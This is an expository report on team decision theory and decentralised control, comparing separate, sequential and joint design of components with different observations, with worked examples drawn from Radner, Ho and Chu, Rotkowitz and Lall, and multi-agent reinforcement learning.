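# Separate and joint design of AI systems whose components see different things

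## What separate and joint design mean

Many AI systems consist of several components, each of which observes part of a situation and chooses its actions based only on what it observes. For example, two robots might push one box, each using its own sensors. Several fault detectors might monitor the same machine from different points, or a group of language-model agents might work on one piece of software, with each agent reading only some of the files. In each case, the result depends on how the components' actions combine, but no component observes the whole situation.

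The builders of such a system can choose the behaviour of all the components together, in one design or one training run. Or different people can build the components separately, perhaps in different companies and years, and somebody can connect them afterwards. Separate design is usually cheaper and often the only option. Whether it reduces performance or makes the system dangerous depends on features of the problem that economists and engineers began to study in the 1950s. Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), an early landmark, studied a particularly simple form of organisation as a first step towards a general theory of organisations.

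### Two questions about knowledge

A component's rule determines how it turns its observations into actions. The information each component has while the system runs is different from the information each designer has while choosing a rule, but the two are easy to confuse, and people use the word "decentralised" for both. A dispatcher who writes the morning's instructions for ten drivers without radios designs all ten rules together, although each driver will see only one stretch of road. Conversely, two firms may build modules for the same car that read the same sensors, without either firm having seen the other's code.

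In *Optimal Structured Static State-Feedback Control Design with Limited Model Information*, Farokhi, Langbort and Johansson (2011) use two graphs to describe one system. The control graph shows which measurements each controller receives during operation. The design graph shows which parts of the mathematical model each controller's designer can use. In their introductory example, three subsystems are arranged in a row and neighbours share measurements, but each controller's designer knows only the coefficients for that controller's own subsystem. They point out that most earlier work on distributed controllers assumed the designer had a model of the whole system.

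They also give reasons for designing components separately. Companies in a supply chain keep their models private. The operators of a chemical plant with thousands of local controllers want to retune one without touching the rest. Manufacturers sell ready-made modules before anyone knows where the modules will run, and a company that releases a language model for general use similarly can't know everywhere it will be used. Rantzer, a control theorist at Lund University, takes an approach between separate and joint design, in which each agent optimises its own action with a local model and negotiates with its neighbours over how they interact.

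### The team problem

A team problem is a decision problem in which several components share one objective but have different information. It has a state x, which stands for everything uncertain and has a known probability distribution. Component i receives an observation yᵢ, which depends on x and perhaps on noise, and its rule gᵢ turns that observation into an action uᵢ = gᵢ(yᵢ). A shared cost c depends on the state and on everybody's actions. The problem is to find the rules that make the expected cost

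J(g₁, …, gₙ) = E[c(x, g₁(y₁), …, gₙ(yₙ))]

as small as possible. Some authors maximise a payoff instead, which changes only the sign.

The designer must find whole functions and fix them before anyone observes anything. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, adds the condition that makes the problem hard, informational feasibility, which means that no decision may depend on information its maker lacks. The common cost distinguishes a team from a game, where the players' interests may conflict. Mahajan and Yüksel, in *Team Decision Theory*, also require that the members agree on the description of the system, including the available actions and the probabilities. Designers who work apart can break that requirement without noticing.

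The information structure specifies which component knows what, and when, while the system runs. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) lists some standard ones. Each controller may immediately learn everything the others have seen and done, or learn it k steps late, in batches every k steps, or never. An information structure is static if no component's action affects what another component observes, and dynamic otherwise. In a dynamic structure, a component can signal, which means acting partly to convey information to another component. Signalling is why Hans Witsenhausen's famous two-component problem from 1968 is so hard.

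Joint, separate and sequential design are ways of choosing the components' rules once the information structure is fixed. In joint design, one designer chooses all the rules together to optimise the performance of the whole system. In separate design, each designer chooses a component's rule without knowing the rules chosen for the others. In sequential design, the designers take the components one after another, with the earlier rules known and fixed.

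Joint design gives the components no extra information while they run, but it requires a larger search beforehand. That search becomes easier as the components have more information in common. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a small example in which two controllers each have a private reading and also see one common reading. All readings and actions are binary. A controller's rule must give an action for each of four combinations of readings, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules per controller and 16 × 16 = 256 pairs to compare. Because both controllers see the common reading, the designer can solve a separate, smaller problem for each of its two values. In each problem, a rule covers only the private reading, which leaves 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, or 32 in total.

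Hovd and Skogestad (1994), in *Sequential Design of Decentralized Controllers*, judge that sequential design, in which engineers tune loops one after another, is probably the most common way to tune the feedback loops of an industrial plant. Tuning all loops at once is numerically very difficult, and tuning them independently may perform poorly because it ignores the details of the other loops. The result of sequential design can depend on the order in which the loops are tuned and is generally not the joint optimum, though it came close in their examples.

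With these definitions, we can split a system's shortfall into two parts. Let J_all be the lowest expected loss that a single decision-maker who sees every observation can reach, J_joint the expected loss of the best jointly designed components, and J_sep the expected loss of separately designed components with the same observations.

- The loss from distributed information is J_joint − J_all.
- The loss from separate design is J_sep − J_joint.

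Neither can be negative, because a decision-maker who sees everything could always imitate the components, and a joint designer could always pick the rules the separate designers picked.

Splitting information between components does not always worsen the best result they can achieve. Mahajan, Martins and colleagues give an example with three states in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*. One component can tell only whether the state is the first, and the other can tell only whether it is the third, so neither can identify the second state when it occurs. Their best pair of rules still has an expected cost of 0.3, the lowest achievable even by someone who sees the state itself.

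### Two readings of one quantity

In a second example, a quantity x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Component 1 reads y₁ = x + n₁ and component 2 reads y₂ = x + n₂, where the noise terms n₁ and n₂ are also normal with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of x and of each other. The components output numbers u₁ and u₂, whose sum should equal x. The loss is the squared error (x − u₁ − u₂)².

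Take first a designer who has only component 1 in mind. If the component outputs a·y₁, the mean squared error is (1 − a)² + a². The first term comes from undershooting x and the second from noise. The minimum is at a = 1/2, where the error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The designer of component 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses one half. When somebody connects the two, the sum is

(y₁ + y₂)/2 = x + (n₁ + n₂)/2.

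The two halves of x add up to x, so the undershoot is gone, but twice as much noise comes through. The error is again 1/2, so the second component has not reduced it.

A joint designer minimizes the error of the sum. If both components multiply their readings by a, that error is (1 − 2a)² + 2a², which is smallest at a = 1/3, where it equals 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3. The loss from separate design is therefore 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, the whole improvement that the second component could have provided. Someone who sees both readings can do no better than 1/3, because for normal variables the best estimate of x from the pair is (y₁ + y₂)/3. The loss from distributed information is 0 because this estimate is a sum with one term for each reading, and each component can compute its own term. Theorems extend this result to a large class of problems with linear rules.

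Sequential design gives an error between those of separate and joint design. For multipliers a and b, the error is (1 − a − b)² + a² + b², and the best a for a given b is (1 − b)/2. Suppose the first designer ignores the second component and picks 1/2. The second designer, who knows this, picks 1/4, and the error is 3/8. If the designers then take turns readjusting, both multipliers converge to 1/3. The designers can also find these values directly by solving a = (1 − b)/2 and b = (1 − a)/2 together. *Static teams with common information* (Afshari and Mahajan, 2017) obtains the best rules for a general class of such problems by solving similar systems of linear equations.

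With more than two components the separate design gets worse than useless:

| Components | Error, each designed as if alone | Error, designed jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/5 |

Three separately designed components do no better than a system that always outputs zero, which has an error of 1. Mahajan and Yüksel state as a general principle that more information does not degrade a team's performance. This holds when the team's rules are optimised jointly, but it fails here because nobody adjusted the old rules when the new component was added.

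A small change to the combiner, the rule that turns the outputs of several components into one output, fixes the problem. So far the combiner has only added the outputs. If it also multiplies the sum by 2/3, two components that each output half their reading yield (2/3)·(y₁ + y₂)/2 = (y₁ + y₂)/3, which is the joint optimum. A designer can fit the factor 2/3 from some past records of the sum and the true x, without knowing how the components work inside. Many ensembles (sets of learned models whose outputs are combined into one prediction) use an ordinary average, which would multiply the sum by 1/2 instead and leave an error of 3/8. Rescaling works here because the full reading can be recovered from half its value. If each component reported only whether its reading was positive, no combiner could recover the lost information.

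If the separate designers had both known the whole problem, each could have solved it and arrived at one third without talking to the other, as long as they chose matching offsets. Component 1 could add 5 to its output while component 2 subtracts 5, and the sum would be the same. Using no offset is an easy choice to agree on without talking, but other problems have no such obvious choice.

### Part-by-part optima

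Suppose two components exchange messages, and each can use format A or format B. The shared payoff, where higher is better, is as follows:

| | Component 2 uses A | Component 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Component 1 uses A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Component 1 uses B** | 0 | 6 |

If both use B, the payoff is 6, and changing either component alone reduces it to 0. A set of rules like this, which no change to a single component can improve, is a part-by-part optimum, or "person-by-person optimal" in the control literature. The best joint choice is A for both, but an engineer who starts with both at B, changes one component at a time and keeps only the changes that help will never reach it. Mahajan and Mannan liken a part-by-part optimum to a local optimum and to a Nash equilibrium in game theory, and warn that it can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best joint choice. For example, if the 10 in the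 table were 1,000, B for both would still be a part-by-part optimum.

Neither component lacks any information in this example, so the missing 4 points are lost entirely because of the design. If the 6 were a 10, two designers who both know the table perfectly may still pick different formats and get nothing. They need a convention, an arbitrary but shared rule for what an action or message means.

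In the two-reading example, every part-by-part optimum is also the best joint choice. Mahajan and Yüksel cite a result, due to Roy Radner in 1962 and later extended, that this holds in any static team whose cost is convex and differentiable in the actions. Arrow's resource problem shows that a small departure from these conditions can remove the guarantee. Each manager holds a supply of one resource and knows only that supply. A joint product uses the resources in equal amounts, so output equals the smallest delivery, and whatever a manager keeps back has a fixed value per unit in another use. Arrow proves that the best rule is for every manager to deliver the whole supply or a common ceiling, whichever is smaller.

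Arrow doesn't specify numbers, so suppose there are two managers, their supplies are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each unit kept back is worth 1/4. The best ceiling is then 1/2, which gives an expected payoff of 17/48. If both managers knew both supplies, each would deliver the smaller supply, and the expected payoff would be 20/48. In this example, distributed information does reduce the expected payoff, by 3/48.

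How much separate design loses depends on what each designer assumes about the partner. Managers who assume the other resource will always suffice deliver everything and reach 16/48, only 1/48 short of the joint design. Managers who expect nothing from the partner keep everything and reach 12/48. That second outcome is a part-by-part optimum, since one delivery without the other produces nothing. Every common ceiling from 0 to 3/4 is also a part-by-part optimum. The theorem about differentiable costs does not apply, because the smallest of several deliveries is a function with a kink.

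### Many time steps

Most AI agents act repeatedly, and their actions change what they and others see next. The standard model for this case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these parts:

- a set of agents, each with its own set of actions and its own set of possible observations;
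- a set of states, with a probability distribution for the first one;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for the current state and all the agents' actions;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations for the actions taken and the state they led to;
- a reward that depends on the state and the joint action and is the same for all agents;
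- a horizon, the number of steps until the process ends, or a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

An agent's rule, or local policy, maps the history of its own actions and observations to its next action. A solution is a joint policy, which has one local policy for each agent, and the best joint policy has the highest expected total reward. A static team problem is roughly the single-step case.

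Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) describe the subject of *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* as centralised planning for distributed agents, which is joint design under distributed information. They prove that finding the best joint policy is far harder in the worst case than planning for one agent. The number of possible policies gives some idea of why. With two agents, two actions, two possible observations and five steps, each agent has 2³¹ (about two billion) deterministic policies based on its observations, and the number of joint policies is the square of that. The difficulty largely disappears if every agent sees the full state, because one planner can then solve an ordinary single-agent problem over joint actions and give each agent its part of the solution.

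Amato sorts learning methods by training and execution, which correspond to design and running in the two questions about knowledge. In centralised training and execution, each agent's action can depend on all the agents' information. Centralised training for decentralised execution, the most common approach, is joint design for components that will later act on their own observations. In decentralised training and execution, each agent learns by itself. This often isn't separate design, because the agents usually learn in the same environment at the same time and each adapts to what the others do. It is more like the case of the designers who took turns readjusting their multipliers. Training agents in different laboratories and bringing them together afterwards is a much clearer case of separate design.

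### Loss, risk and the kinds of evidence

A loss, as defined above, is a gap in expected performance, measured in the units of the task, such as squared error, reward or accuracy. Risk is the likelihood and severity of outcomes that the system must not produce, such as a collision, an unstable plant or a dangerous request that passes every safeguard. Statisticians also use "risk" to mean expected loss, which is a different quantity. Mahajan and colleagues list risk, safety and stability among the objectives that a designer may adopt in place of expected cost.

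Loss and risk can change separately. Suppose two safeguards each miss one attack in a hundred. One attack in ten thousand passes both if their misses are independent, but one in a hundred does if they miss the same attacks, even though each safeguard's own miss rate is the same in both cases. A designer may also accept some loss to reduce risk. The sequential method of Hovd and Skogestad requires the plant to be stable after each loop is added, which is one reason it cannot in general reach the joint optimum. In return, the plant stays stable if loops later fail in the reverse order of their design. Separate design can also increase risk. Farokhi and colleagues note that methods which treat each subsystem alone work well when the subsystems barely affect one another, but lose even the guarantee of stability as the coupling grows.

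For a problem with stated probabilities and costs, mathematicians can calculate both losses or prove that one of them is zero, but it is often doubtful that a real system meets the assumptions. Experimenters can estimate the loss from separate design by training the same agents, with the same observations, once together and once apart, and comparing the results. The training method may find joint behavior that falls well short of the true joint optimum, in which case the estimate is too low.

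Researchers cannot do either calculation by measuring released models, because nobody has a jointly designed version of two rival companies' models to compare with the actual pair. They can measure how the pair performs when connected and whether the two models fail on the same inputs. The second measurement bears more directly on risk than on loss. Calling such models "separate" also needs some care, since companies that never spoke to each other may have trained them on much the same text.

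## When theory says that little or nothing is lost

Since the 1960s, mathematicians have proved that some classes of team problems are much easier than the general case. Very few of their theorems show that designers can build components separately, and those that do have narrow conditions. Most establish something weaker. Some show that a controller loses nothing by first estimating the state and then acting on the estimate, so a designer can separate estimation from control. Others show that a joint designer can compute the best rules with reasonable effort.

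### One controller with a complete memory

The separation principle applies to a single controller whose problem is linear, quadratic and Gaussian (LQG). In such a problem, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus noise, and each reading is a weighted sum of the parts of the state, plus noise. The controller aims to minimize a sum of squares of the state and the actions, and all the noise is normally distributed.

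The best controller then has two parts. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of the state and corrects it after each reading, in proportion to the gap between the reading and the filter's prediction. A matrix of control gains then multiplies the estimate to give the action. The filter depends on the dynamics and the noise, and the control gains depend on the dynamics and the cost function. Two engineers who share a model of the dynamics can therefore calculate the two parts separately, and the combined controller will still be optimal. This result applies only to the two parts of a single controller.

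A two-step example shows why it works. A quantity starts at x₀, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and a controller has to bring it close to 0. The controller reads y₀ = x₀ + v₀ and adds a correction u₀, which changes the quantity to x₁ = x₀ + u₀. It then reads y₁ = x₁ + v₁ and adds a second correction u₁, which gives the final value x₁ + u₁. The noise terms v₀ and v₁ are independent and have variance 1. The objective to minimize is the square of the final value plus a penalty on the squared corrections.

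A controller that remembers u₀ can subtract it from the second reading to get y₁ − u₀ = x₀ + v₁, which is a second reading of x₀. As in the two-reading example, its best estimate then has a mean squared error of 1/3, whatever u₀ was. The designer can therefore choose u₀ without considering how it affects the accuracy of the later estimate. If x̂ is the estimate of x₁, the expected square of the final value is (x̂ + u₁)² + 1/3. The 1/3 does not depend on u₁, so the controller should act as if the estimate were exact. Control theorists call this stronger property certainty equivalence.

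Now suppose the controller no longer has y₀ and u₀ at the second step. If it did nothing in the first step, x₁ has variance 1, and the best estimate from y₁ alone has an error of 1/2. If it subtracted half of its first reading, x₁ has variance 1/2 and the error is 1/3. The first correction now affects how accurately the controller can estimate x₁, so the designer has to consider estimation when choosing it.

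Başar's *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* calls these two effects of control "action" and "probing". Separation holds in problems that control theorists call neutral, where the choice of earlier control rules cannot change the quality of later information. Limited memory, unknown parameters in the dynamics, or several control stations with different measurements can make a problem non-neutral. Witsenhausen's two-step problem is LQG except that its controller has no memory.

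The choice of what to measure can have the same effect. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (Kreidl, 2025) gives the example of a physician who can treat a patient now or order tests first. Tests delay treatment but improve the physician's later knowledge of the patient's condition, so the physician has to weigh the delay against the added knowledge.

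Even in the LQG case, the proof is harder than the two-step example suggests. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) traces the difficulty to the fact that control and readings depend on each other. A nonlinear control rule can make the state's distribution non-normal, which some early proofs overlooked. The paper proves the principle for control rules that act on individual records of readings, and extends it to a broader class of noise.

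Part of the principle survives without linear dynamics. As Mahajan and colleagues explain, a single controller that remembers everything can always calculate the probability of each possible state and choose its action from those probabilities alone. A designer can program that calculation without knowing the objective, but whoever chooses the action rule has to consider how each action will change later probabilities.

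### Static teams

Radner's theorem of 1962 concerns several components that each act once on different information. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, restate and prove it. Let ξ stand for all the random quantities, which have a joint normal distribution. Component i observes zᵢ, a linear function of ξ, and no action affects any observation. The shared cost is

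½uᵀQu + uᵀSξ + uᵀc,

where u lists all the actions, and Q, S and c hold coefficients that every component knows. The matrix Q is positive definite, which makes the cost strictly convex in the actions, like a bowl with a single lowest point. Under these conditions there is exactly one best set of rules, and every rule in it is linear, meaning a matrix times the observation plus a constant.

The proof begins with one component and holds the other rules fixed. The best action uᵢ for the observation zᵢ satisfies

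Qᵢᵢuᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Qᵢⱼ E[uⱼ | zᵢ] + Sᵢ E[ξ | zᵢ] + cᵢ = 0.

Because of the second term, the component has to predict its partners' actions from its own observation. For normal variables, the best prediction of one from another is linear. So if the partners use linear rules, both expectations are linear in zᵢ, and so is the best reply. Ho and Chu substitute linear rules with unknown coefficients into all these equations and obtain a system of linear equations with exactly one solution.

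So far this is only a part-by-part optimum, because each equation covers a change to one component. But the expected cost is strictly convex in all the rules together, so only one set of rules satisfies every equation, and it is the global minimum even when nonlinear rules are allowed. With the other convex and differentiable costs mentioned earlier, part-by-part optima are still global, but the best rules may be nonlinear.

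The designers of the two-reading example can use this theorem. Its cost depends only on the sum of the outputs, so it is convex but not strictly convex, and the designers must still agree on offsets. The best multipliers are unique, however. As before, the best reply to a partner's multiplier b is (1 − b)/2. Suppose designer 1 begins as if the partner's output were always zero, and the two then answer each other in turn:

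| Turn | Designer | New multiplier | Error of the sum | Excess over 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/24 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/8 | 11/32 | 1/96 |
| 4 | 2 | 5/16 | 43/128 | 1/384 |
| 5 | 1 | 11/32 | 171/512 | 1/1536 |

Each new multiplier is half as far from 1/3 as the last, and on the opposite side. The excess error falls to a quarter of its previous value with each turn, and after five turns it is less than 0.001.

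In this process, each designer announces only one number per turn and can keep their own sensor's specifications private. Designer 1, for example, minimises (1 − a − b)² + a², which contains the partner's multiplier b but not the noise in the partner's sensor. If the two noise terms were correlated, the designers would also need to know the correlation. The process is still not separate design, because each designer responds to a rule that the other has announced.

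Taking turns also matters. Suppose three designers all start with a multiplier of 1/2 and readjust at the same time. Each sees that the other two multipliers add up to 1 and changes its own to 0. In the next round, each sees two zeros and returns to 1/2. This continues forever, and the error is 1 in every round. If only one designer changes at a time, the error can never rise, and the multipliers approach the joint optimum of 1/4.

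When Radner's theorem applies, a joint designer can compute the best rules, and designers who exchange their rules can reach the same rules step by step. The general static team problem is much harder. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists.

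### When actions affect what others observe

Radner's theorem doesn't apply directly to dynamic teams, but Ho and Chu found a large class of them that a designer can convert into static ones. In their terms, component j precedes component i if j's action affects what i observes, directly or through a chain of other components. The information structure is partially nested if, whenever j precedes i, component i knows everything that j knew when it acted.

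The two-step control problem becomes a team of this kind if we assign its steps to different components. Component 1 sees y₀ and chooses u₀. Component 2 sees both y₀ and y₁ = x₀ + u₀ + v₁. Component 2 also has component 1's rule, so it can calculate u₀ from y₀ and subtract it from y₁. This leaves y₀ and x₀ + v₁, neither of which depends on either component's action.

Ho and Chu repeat this subtraction down the chain of components until the whole team is static. Radner's theorem then shows that the best rules are unique and linear in the reduced observations. They are also linear in the original observations, because every subtraction was linear. The LQG problem for one controller is a special case in which each time step is treated as a separate team member and, because the controller has memory, each member has the information that earlier members had.

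Some practical information structures pass the test:

- Two controllers run coupled systems and share all their records with a delay of one step. An action takes at least one step to affect the other's readings, and by then the other controller has the record behind it.
- If a third system affects the first only through the second, the first controller can wait two steps for the third's records.
- In a chain of command where information flows only downwards, subordinates at the same level need not communicate with one another.

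The reduction to a static team, which is the first half of the argument, does not require a quadratic cost or normal distributions. It works for nonlinear systems too, as long as the follower can undo the effect of the earlier actions. But for teams that are not LQG, the resulting static team may be one that nobody knows how to solve. The reduction fails if component 1 randomises, because component 2 can then no longer work out component 1's action from what component 1 saw.

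Ho and Chu make a design assumption that is easy to overlook, which is that the team can agree on its rules in advance. Suppose component 1 originally subtracted half its reading, so u₀ = −y₀/2, and the designer of component 2 relied on that rule. Somebody later replaces component 1 with a version that does nothing at the first step. Component 2 still adds y₀/2 to y₁ to undo a correction that never happened. Its estimate of x₁ is then y₁/3, with a mean squared error of 5/9. The error would be 1/3 if component 2 used the correct rule, and 1/2 for a simpler component that had never seen y₀. Component 2 does worse than the simpler component because it interprets y₀ using a rule that component 1 no longer follows.

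A message that contains u₀ itself would prevent this. Ho and Chu drop such messages from their model as redundant, since a component that knows its partner's observation and rule can calculate the action. When different builders make the components, the message is an easy way to protect against an unannounced change.

A team can have linear optimal rules even when its information structure isn't partially nested. Başar discusses a component that sees x and sends a signal u₀ through a noisy channel to a second component, which has to estimate x. The cost is the squared error of the estimate plus a penalty on the squared signal. The structure isn't partially nested because the first component's action affects what the second observes, but the second doesn't know x. The proof derives a lower bound on the cost by comparing the most information the channel can carry at a given signal strength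 with the least information a given accuracy requires, and linear rules reach this bound.

Suppose x and the channel noise both have variance 1 and the weight on signal power is 1/4. The best rules are then to send x itself and estimate it as half of the received signal, for a total loss of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. But the designers may not find these rules if they take turns optimizing their own rule against the other's. If the sender always sends 0, the receiver does best to ignore the signal, and if the receiver ignores the signal, the sender does best to send 0. This pair of rules is a part-by-part optimum with a loss of 1.

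Separate designers who both know the whole problem face a different difficulty. Sending −x and reversing the sign at the other end works just as well as sending x. A joint designer can write down the best rules for this problem in one line, but if separate designers pick different conventions, the loss is 11/4, which is much worse than with no communication.

### Quadratic invariance

Engineers often restrict controllers to linear rules, but finding the best linear rules can still be intractable, because the objective being minimized is generally not a convex function of the controller. In a convex problem, every local minimum is a global one, and standard software finds it reliably. *A Characterization of Convex Problems in Decentralized Control* (Rotkowitz and Lall, 2005) gives a condition under which a designer can rewrite the problem in convex form.

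Let K be a linear controller, which turns readings into actions, and let G describe how actions affect readings. The information structure limits K to a set S. For example, if controller 1 cannot see reading 2, the corresponding entry of K must be zero. The set S is quadratically invariant under G if KGK belongs to S for every K in S.

The product KGK describes one trip around the feedback loop. A controller reacts to a reading, its action changes other readings, and controllers react to those changes. Adding up all the trips gives the total response of the actions to a disturbance in the readings:

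R = K + KGK + KGKGK + …

For a plant that is already stable, the whole system's behaviour is a linear function of R, so the usual measures of performance are convex in R. For the design problem to be convex, the allowed controllers must also produce a convex set of responses. If KGK is in S for every K in S, then so is every later term in the sum, and Rotkowitz and Lall prove that the set of possible responses is S itself. A designer can then search S for the best R and recover the controller from it. Rotkowitz and Lall extend the method to unstable plants that some stable controller in S can stabilise.

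In a small example, each of two controllers has one reading and one action. A disturbance d₁ reaches reading 1, a disturbance d₂ reaches reading 2, and the action u₁ also shifts reading 2 by the same amount. Actions have no other effect on the readings. If each controller sees only its own reading, the rules are

u₁ = k₁d₁

u₂ = k₂(d₂ + u₁) = k₂d₂ + k₁k₂d₁.

Here K has k₁ and k₂ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The product KGK has a single nonzero entry, k₁k₂, in a position where K must have a zero, so the test fails. A direct calculation also shows why the problem is not convex. The responses of u₁ to d₁, of u₂ to d₂ and of u₂ to d₁ are (1, 1, 1) when k₁ = k₂ = 1 and (−1, −1, 1) when k₁ = k₂ = −1. The midpoint is (0, 0, 1), which no allowed controller can produce, because the first two responses are zero only if k₁ and k₂ are both zero, and then u₂ cannot respond to d₁.

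If controller 2 also sees reading 1, with a gain of c, its response to d₁ becomes c + k₁k₂, which the designer can set to any value by choosing c. The possible responses then fill all of S, and the test succeeds.

Rotkowitz and Lall derive a general test of this kind for restrictions on who sees what. If a controller sees one reading and its action affects a second, any controller that sees the second reading must also see the first. This is very close to Ho and Chu's condition. A system therefore fails the test whenever each subsystem's controller sees only that subsystem's readings and any subsystem affects another. Rotkowitz and Lall's condition holds for networks of controllers that can send each other information faster than the effects of their actions spread through the plant. It also covers some cases that have nothing to do with who sees what, such as symmetric controllers for a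 symmetric plant.

*Convexity of Decentralized Controller Synthesis* (Lessard and Lall, 2016) proves the converse. If S is a linear space and the set of responses is convex, then, under some technical conditions, S must be quadratically invariant. The same holds for the set of possible behaviours of the whole system if the plant meets certain invertibility conditions, which the usual assumptions of LQG control guarantee. Without these invertibility conditions, the set of behaviours can be convex even if S is not quadratically invariant.

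All of this concerns a joint designer. In the example that passes the test, suppose the designer wants u₂'s response to d₁ to be r. The designer must then set c = r − k₁k₂, so controller 2's rule depends on controller 1's gain, k₁. For instance, with k₁ = k₂ = −1/2 and r = 0, the gain c is −1/4. If somebody later changes k₁ to −1 but leaves c unchanged, controller 2's response to d₁ becomes 1/4 instead of 0. Quadratic invariance helps a designer find the best combination of rules, but those rules still depend on one another.

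### Linear rules that do not come apart

*Optimal Control of Two-Player Systems with Output Feedback* (Lessard and Lall, 2013) shows how far this dependence can go even when the best rules are linear and easy to compute. In its two-component problem, subsystem 1 affects subsystem 2, but not the reverse. Component 1 sees only noisy readings of subsystem 1, and its action affects both subsystems. Component 2 sees the readings of both subsystems, but its action affects only subsystem 2. The information structure is partially nested and quadratically invariant.

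Let x̂ be the estimate of the whole state from component 1's information, and let e₁ and e₂ be the amounts by which component 2's better-informed estimates of the two subsystems differ from it. The optimal rules are

u₁ = K₁x̂

u₂ = K₂x̂ + He₁ + Je₂.

Component 1 thus acts exactly as it would if one decision-maker controlled everything and had only component 1's readings. Component 2 adds a correction based on what it knows that component 1 doesn't.

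The rules resemble those of the separation principle, with estimates first and gains second, but the gain H cannot be designed separately from the estimator. The gains K₁, K₂ and J come from standard equations that contain the dynamics and the cost function but not the noise. To find H, the designer has to solve linear equations that contain both the cost function and the noise levels, together with the equations for component 1's estimator. In general, a noisier sensor on subsystem 1 changes how strongly component 2 should act, and a larger penalty on component 2's action changes how component 1 should interpret its readings. Lessard and Lall point out that component 1's estimator is optimal only if component 2 follows the optimal policy. With a single controller, the best estimator does not depend on the control policy.

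Joint design still takes only about as much computation as designing one central controller. Estimation and control separate again in several special cases. In one, component 1 measures its subsystem without noise. In another, the two subsystems do not affect each other and have independent noise, though the cost function may still link them. In both cases, component 2's extra readings do not improve on component 1's estimate of subsystem 1, so e₁ is zero and H drops out.

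The paper also gives a formula for the loss from distributed information. This loss is small if even a central controller would make little use of the second subsystem's readings, or little use of component 1's action. But the loss can be unlimited. In one example, only component 1 can influence an unstable part of the plant, and only component 2 can observe it. A central controller can stabilise the plant, but no pair of linear controllers with this information structure can.

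### A coordinator who sees what everyone shares

The common-information method works for problems that are neither linear nor Gaussian. The earlier example with 256 pairs of rules used it for a single decision. Nayyar and colleagues extend it to problems with many time steps in which components share part of their past observations and actions. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the information of each component into common information, which all components have and keep, and private information.
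2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. At each time step, the coordinator gives every component a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to each possible value of its private information.
3. Treat the coordinator as a single decision-maker with incomplete information. The coordinator doesn't need the whole history, only the probability of each combination of the state and the components' private information, given the common information. Standard methods for one decision-maker then work backwards from the last step to find the best prescriptions.
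4. Check that the original components can do the same. The coordinator uses only what every component knows, so each component can calculate the prescriptions for itself.
5. Translate the coordinator's solution into rules for the components.

Suppose, for example, two road junctions have controllers that share all their records with a delay of two steps. Everything older than the delay is common information. Each controller's private information is its current reading, its previous reading and its last action. However long the system runs, each controller's best rule depends only on these three items and on the probabilities that both controllers calculate from the shared records.

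The work grows quickly with the amount of private information. If all three private items are binary, a prescription must give an action for each of eight combinations. Each controller then has 2⁸ = 256 possible prescriptions, so there are 65,536 pairs to compare at every step and for every set of probabilities the coordinator might hold. If there is no private information, the problem becomes an ordinary one for a single decision-maker. The method saves nothing when there is no common information, because the designer must still choose entire rules for everyone in advance.

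The method provides a way to compute the joint design. The coordinator is fictitious and the components need no extra messages, but every component has to run the same coordination strategy. When several sets of prescriptions are equally good, two teams that write the software separately may break ties differently, and their components may then follow prescriptions from different solutions.

An older technique sometimes lets designers determine the form of one component's rule without knowing the other components' rules. They fix all the rules except one and work out the best choice for the remaining one. If that choice has the same form whatever the other rules are, the jointly optimal rule must have that form too. Mahajan and colleagues describe two sensors that test the same yes-or-no hypothesis and incur a penalty for each measurement. Whatever the other sensor does, each should keep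 measuring while the probability it assigns to the hypothesis lies between two thresholds, and stop once it leaves that range. Designers can therefore build the software for such rules separately, although the values of each sensor's thresholds still depend on the other sensor.

### Teams that share one rule

Many teams consist of copies of the same program, so their designer chooses only one rule. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies what a gradual search for such a rule can find. It assumes that the components have interchangeable roles and the same payoff, and that the rule may randomise. A rule is a symmetric local optimum if no small change, made to all the copies at once, can raise the payoff. The paper proves that no change to a single copy, however large, can raise the payoff either, so the rule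 is what this report calls a part-by-part optimum.

The proof is by contradiction. The shared rule is assumed to be a local optimum, yet one copy could gain by switching to some action. Every copy then shifts a tiny probability towards that action. With ten copies and a shift of 0.001, the chance that exactly one changes its action is about 1 in 100, and the chance that two or more do is less than 1 in 20,000. For a small enough shift, the gain from single changes outweighs any harm from simultaneous ones. A small change would therefore improve the shared rule, so it could not have been a local optimum.

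A part-by-part optimum may still be poor. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same group. If both taxis must follow the same rule, the best rule is to toss a coin, which gives 1.5 on average. While one taxi tosses a coin, nothing the other does can change that average. But if one taxi becomes even slightly more likely to choose the home group, the other does best to choose the work group, and together they can raise the average towards 2.

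If agents that share one set of parameters have been trained to a symmetric local optimum, retraining a single agent therefore cannot improve the team. Improving it requires changing at least two agents at once.

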